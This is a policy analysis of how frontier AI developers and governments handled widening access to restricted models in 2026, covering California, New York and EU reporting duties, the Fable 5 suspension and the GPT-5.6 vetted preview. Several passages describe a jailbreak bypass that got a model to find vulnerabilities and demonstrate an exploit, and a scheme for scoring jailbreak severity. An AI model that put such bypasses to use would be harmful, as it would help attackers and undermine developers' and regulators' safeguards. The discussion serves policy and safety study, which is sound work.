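Reliance on the models probably makes access harder to withdraw than protest does. In August Anthropic began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into the products that hospitals, utilities and banks use to defend themselves. These customers can't prompt the model directly, which limits misuse. But once their defences depend on it, withdrawing Mythos could leave them exposed to attack, so Anthropic would have a good safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep it running. Access was easy to revoke when 50 organisations were trying out a preview, but it becomes steadily harder to revoke as this reliance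 grows.

Competition also pushes developers to widen access, because once rivals offer the same ability, restricting it loses a developer more sales and prevents less harm. The return of face editing in DALL-E 2 fits this pattern, though the timing could be a coincidence.

Anthropic has widened access fairly closely in line with risk, which suggests it wasn't simply giving in to customers. It first restored access for everyday biology questions and for finding flaws in source code, where honest demand is high and the extra danger seems low. Almost eight months after it announced Mythos Preview, it still blocked the public from writing exploits with its strongest models. It also gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that more harmless requests would be flagged than with Opus 5.

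Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 showed that it can switch off a widely used model almost immediately. But it was following a government order, over a bypass it considered minor, so its willingness to stop over a serious problem remains untested. No developer in the table is known to have reversed a widening of access on its own initiative because of what happened afterwards. Perhaps nothing bad enough happened, or the companies did not notice when it did, or they were reluctant to act.

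On balance, the table supports gradual widening where a new model was involved, because those steps brought new evidence before the company went further. It supports the sceptics on changes to existing models, where the company usually had more information than it published and nobody outside is known to have checked the change. Fixing this would take little extra work. Anthropic must have run the old and new biology filters on harmful requests before 7 August to verify the new one, and it could have published how many requests each filter missed.

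## Government review and the legal meaning of release

A developer that loosens a filter without publishing new test results usually breaks no law. California, New York and the European Union all require reports on the most advanced models, but the main duty to report begins when a model first reaches outsiders, not when the developer gives more of them access. In the summer of 2026, the US government intervened twice over a wider release, once with export controls and once with a request.

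### Which step triggers a duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, change or copy a model, or build it into other software. A developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how far outside evaluators took part.

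Releasing a model to even one outside customer counts as deployment, whether the developer calls it a preview, a beta or a finished product. The only exception is giving someone the model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and requires much the same report, according to the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the amended law's effective date, so the law did not apply to any launch in 2026.

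Under the EU's AI Act, the main duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. The law firm Freshfields says this means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Access through an API counts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same reading but notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

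Some duties start even earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. In California, a large developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. New York will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. So a company that withholds a model completely still has some legal duties.

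### A preview for 20 companies

Suppose a developer gives a new model to 20 companies as a preview and opens it to everyone a month later without retraining it. Under California law the 20 companies are third parties, so the developer has to publish its report by the first day of the preview. The general release requires no new report, because the model is neither new nor substantially modified.

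The developer could argue instead that the preview was mainly an evaluation, so the report would be due at the general release. That argument would be hard to defend if the companies paid for the model and used it in their ordinary work. Either way, the developer publishes one report for two quite different levels of exposure.

SB 53 also gives large developers a lot of discretion over what counts as a substantial modification, since each describes in its own safety framework how it decides this. The phrase refers to the model, while partial release works mostly by changing the system around it. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August, for example, it could reasonably have concluded that it had not modified the model.

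SB 53 still gives the developer an indirect reason to update the report, because it prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer originally reported that the risk was low because only 20 vetted companies had access, leaving the report unchanged after the general release might mislead readers. But a developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time, so the prohibition is a weak substitute for a duty to report again.

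In the EU, the duties begin with the preview if the developer supplies the model to even one participating company on the EU market. If the developer limits the preview to the US, they begin with the general release, assuming that includes Europe. In that case, European regulators might get a report that deals properly with public access, because the developer would have to write it for the wider release.

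The AI Act's idea of first availability gives little guidance on the later step, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives more. Developers can sign this voluntary code as one way to show that they comply with the Act. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code lists staged access as one example of a safeguard. A developer might limit API access to vetted users, then expand it "based on post-market monitoring", which means watching how people use the model and what goes wrong. If a signatory finds the risks unacceptable, it can restrict the release, but it must also add safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead.

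Each signatory gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it places a model on the market. If the office agrees, the signatory can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and identify foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If the explanation relies on vetting users, opening access to everyone would be one such condition. The signatory must update the report when something materially undermines the report's reasoning, and the code gives a material change in the model's use as an example.

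The deadline for the update is less clear. If a deliberate "change to a model" triggers it, the signatory must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, the signatory only has to finish within a reasonable time. A developer that adds users without retraining the model could argue that the looser deadline applies, and might then finish its assessment after the public had access. A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 in nine weeks, so the whole restricted period could easily fall between two such reports.

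| Rule | When the preview starts | When the developer admits everyone |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public report, unless the preview is mainly for development or evaluation | No new report for an unmodified model, unless that exception delayed the first one |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | The same |
| EU AI Act | Main duties begin if the preview reaches the EU market | Main duties begin now if the preview did not reach the EU market |
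| EU code of practice | Model Report to the AI Office if the preview reaches the EU market | Updated report if wider use materially undermines the case for safety |

Claude Mythos Preview shows how uncertain the first column can be. Glasswing members were using the model to secure their own software, which may count as deployment under California's SB 53, and that may be one reason Anthropic published a system card for it in April. The card's statement that the model "has not been released" fits the everyday meaning of "released" better than it fits the state's definition of deployment.

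CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* suggests that Anthropic could probably have relied on an EU exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. That reading seems generous, because the programme had a listed price and its members used the model on real systems. But the Commission had no power to enforce the rules for such models until 2 August 2026. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman said in May that the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once those powers began. Until then, EU officials largely depended on developers to grant access voluntarily.

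The state laws also have a gap in what they count as catastrophic. Both include expert-level help with biological weapons, but they include cyberattacks only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used Mythos to write exploits and then directed the attack personally, the attack would apparently fall outside that definition, however much damage it did. This is close to the danger that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The developer would still have to publish a report, but the law would not require its risk summary to cover this kind of attack.

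### What Google's "experimental" label did

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why it matters that the newer laws apply regardless of labels such as "experimental". Google launched the model under that label on 25 March 2025, at first for developers and paying subscribers, and opened it to free users of the Gemini app within days. It did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, until mid-April.

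Critics complained that Google had made its most capable model available to the public without disclosing its safety test results. In 2023 Google had promised the White House it would publish reports on all significant new public releases. It had also signed the safety commitments that governments and AI companies agreed to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

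Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in April that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. Doshi said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, get feedback and improve it before the full launch. Google had already run safety tests and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. It later told the parliamentarians that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

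The card came out before general availability in June, so it was early by Google's standard but about three weeks late by the critics'. Google may well have done the tests it described, but people were using the model before they could check the results, and the label did not limit that use. I think the critics were right about the timing, because a report on public safety is most useful when the public gets access.

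If SB 53 had applied at the time and the model had been large enough, Google would very likely have needed to publish its report on 25 March. Google could plausibly have argued that collecting feedback to improve the model fell under the exception for development and evaluation, but it would have had to show that this was its primary purpose in giving the public a free chatbot. The EU's definition would have been even harder to avoid, because it covers free products and has no category for experimental ones. The "experimental" label could still affect a company's voluntary promises, because the company mostly decides what those promises mean.

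### The Fable 5 recall

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, then found a bypass. According to Anthropic, the bypass got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one.

After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

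Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the government feared people could bypass the safeguards on a model that threatened national security if misused. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it had not received a detailed written explanation. It also argued that no company could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new models from launching.

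Anthropic then tested whether the bypass had exposed any unusual capabilities. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of these models were already available abroad, and Kimi is a Chinese model.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford University security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, and said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

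This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how strong the safeguards were, because someone who gets past a filter to reach something harmless may be able to go further. AISI had already done so in its unfinished tests before the launch. That result would have been a better reason for concern than Amazon's report, but public accounts of the government's position mention only the bypass Amazon reported.

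Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. They might keep a hostile government from using a model, though a spy agency could probably find an American account to use. If Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass. Because it could not, the order cut off all its customers, honest or not. Companies whose software automatically used Anthropic's newest model had to find where they depended on it and switch to another one.

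The government restored the less protected model first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could again give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed blocked. This order makes sense in terms of exposure, because the government could check the short list of organisations receiving Mythos 5, while Fable 5 would be open to anyone who found a similar bypass.

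Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI's view applied to the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the government needed to take the model off the market while Anthropic fixed a narrow fault. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of almost three weeks.

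The dispute was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak, for which the industry had no agreed measure. Anthropic responded by drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It uses four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
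- how easily others can find or obtain it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first of these. A shared scale would help a government decide when a fault justifies withdrawing a model, but someone other than the developer would need to do the scoring. Anthropic had an interest in the bypass scoring low, although Stamos's review also supports a low score.

Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so they could test both before a broad release. This may matter more than the new classifier. Amazon's report set off a crisis because it arrived after the public launch, when the only quick remedy was to withdraw the product.

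### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's next launch closely matched the example of 20 companies. On 26 June it announced three versions of GPT-5.6, the most powerful being Sol, and limited all three to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the government had approved each participant. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected restrictions this severe.

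In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe a procedure in which OpenAI shares names and the government gives feedback. OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, but refusing the government's request would have been risky because the government had forced a rival's best models off the market two weeks earlier.

OpenAI's own policy did not call for such a small group. Sol's strongest gains were in cybersecurity, but OpenAI judged that the model fell short of the company's Critical threshold. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of exploits but did not produce a working one. OpenAI did describe a phased release as a sensible response to uncertainty about what people might do by combining Sol with other tools, so it might have chosen a preview anyway, though probably with more customers and without government approval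 of each one.

OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wider release. The preview was too small to help many defenders or reveal much about misuse.

Over the next two weeks, CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

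A White House official denied that the government had approved the launch. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This seems right about the law on releasing new models, but it is hard to accept as an account of what happened, since OpenAI says it limited the launch at the government's request to customers the government had cleared. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, went further, reporting that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

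Critics called this a licensing system without the protections of a formal one. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described it as "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball complained that it had no consistent rules. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, a company can't tell whether officials are treating it like its competitors. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because it had been fighting with the Pentagon for months over limits on military use of its models. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but through a negotiated preview rather than the shutdown it imposed on Anthropic.

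### The executive order and its framework

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June meant to make this process more regular. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

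The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

The 30-day period had been disputed. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

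Under the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release, which usually happens later. If a developer gave a model to 20 companies in May and to the public in August, the government would get access before May. The order sets no second period before the public release. If the order had been in force in the spring, it would have given officials time with Mythos Preview before Glasswing began, but it would not clearly have called for another review before Fable 5 went on sale. The developer could offer one, as Anthropic has since promised to do.

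The order also measures only cyber capabilities. A developer that loosened a biology filter would not need to consult anyone under it, even voluntarily.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, because the criteria are classified. It also warns that a voluntary scheme can become a practical requirement once most competitors take part. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train for the test. But these risks don't explain why the rules for choosing trusted partners or ending a restriction would need to be secret.

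The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials went through it with invited companies, including Nvidia, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Companies outside those meetings did not know what it contained, and it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

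The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. This is a reasonable complaint about a scheme that helps decide who gets a new model early. Leaving out open-source developers is also a practical problem, because nobody can reverse an open-weight release.

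It is therefore unclear how the government has used the framework since. No model is publicly known to have received the "covered" designation, and no developer is known to have described a launch that followed the framework from start to finish. The framework may be in regular use without public disclosure. Anthropic has said that the government helps review applicants for its most permissive cybersecurity tier, but that doesn't show that the framework governs those reviews.

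At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement at the White House. Meta and xAI had played little visible part in the summer's disputes. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the agreement called for independent audits, better internal controls and a board committee to review progress. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Audits could eventually cover later changes to access, but the reported commitments do not specifically mention the move from a preview to general release.

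### Whether the government looked harder at the widening

The public record of government involvement in these launches is thin, and most of it comes from the companies or from unnamed sources.

| Step in 2026 | What the government did | When | Test results from the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | Government organisations were among the outside testers | Around the launch | A UK evaluation; no US one identified |
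| Anthropic puts Fable 5 on general sale | Imposed export controls; CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | After the launch | A one-sentence summary by Anthropic |
| OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | Saw the model for about a month and cleared the customers | Before the launch | Not identified |
| OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to everyone | CAISI did more testing | Before the launch | Not identified |

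The US government seems to have examined Fable 5, the wider release, more closely than Mythos Preview, the first one. It spent 18 days on Fable 5's safeguards, whereas nothing public suggests that it tried to delay or change the launch of Mythos Preview. But the review came after the public already had Fable 5, and it came because Amazon reported a fault. Without that report, Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale with no such review.

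GPT-5.6 is the better example of how a review of wider access could work. The government saw the model before the preview, and CAISI tested it again before the general release, when the release was still easy to delay. But it is unclear whether the second review was more thorough than the first, which lasted about a month and included a check on every customer. Outsiders don't know what CAISI tested in those 13 days, or what result would have led it to object.

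Both cases are evidence against the sceptical view that access always widens with less scrutiny than the original release received. But they are weak evidence about what usually happens, because officials were improvising in the same few weeks over two of the most closely watched models in the world. Anthropic announced no government tests of its less publicised changes to access in August.

The permanent rules mostly focus on a model's first release. The EU code is the main exception, but its reports go to the AI Office, not the public. A simple improvement would be to require developers to publish a short report whenever they make a restricted model generally available, even if the model has not changed. OpenAI's two-week preview suggests that a check at that point need not delay a launch for long.
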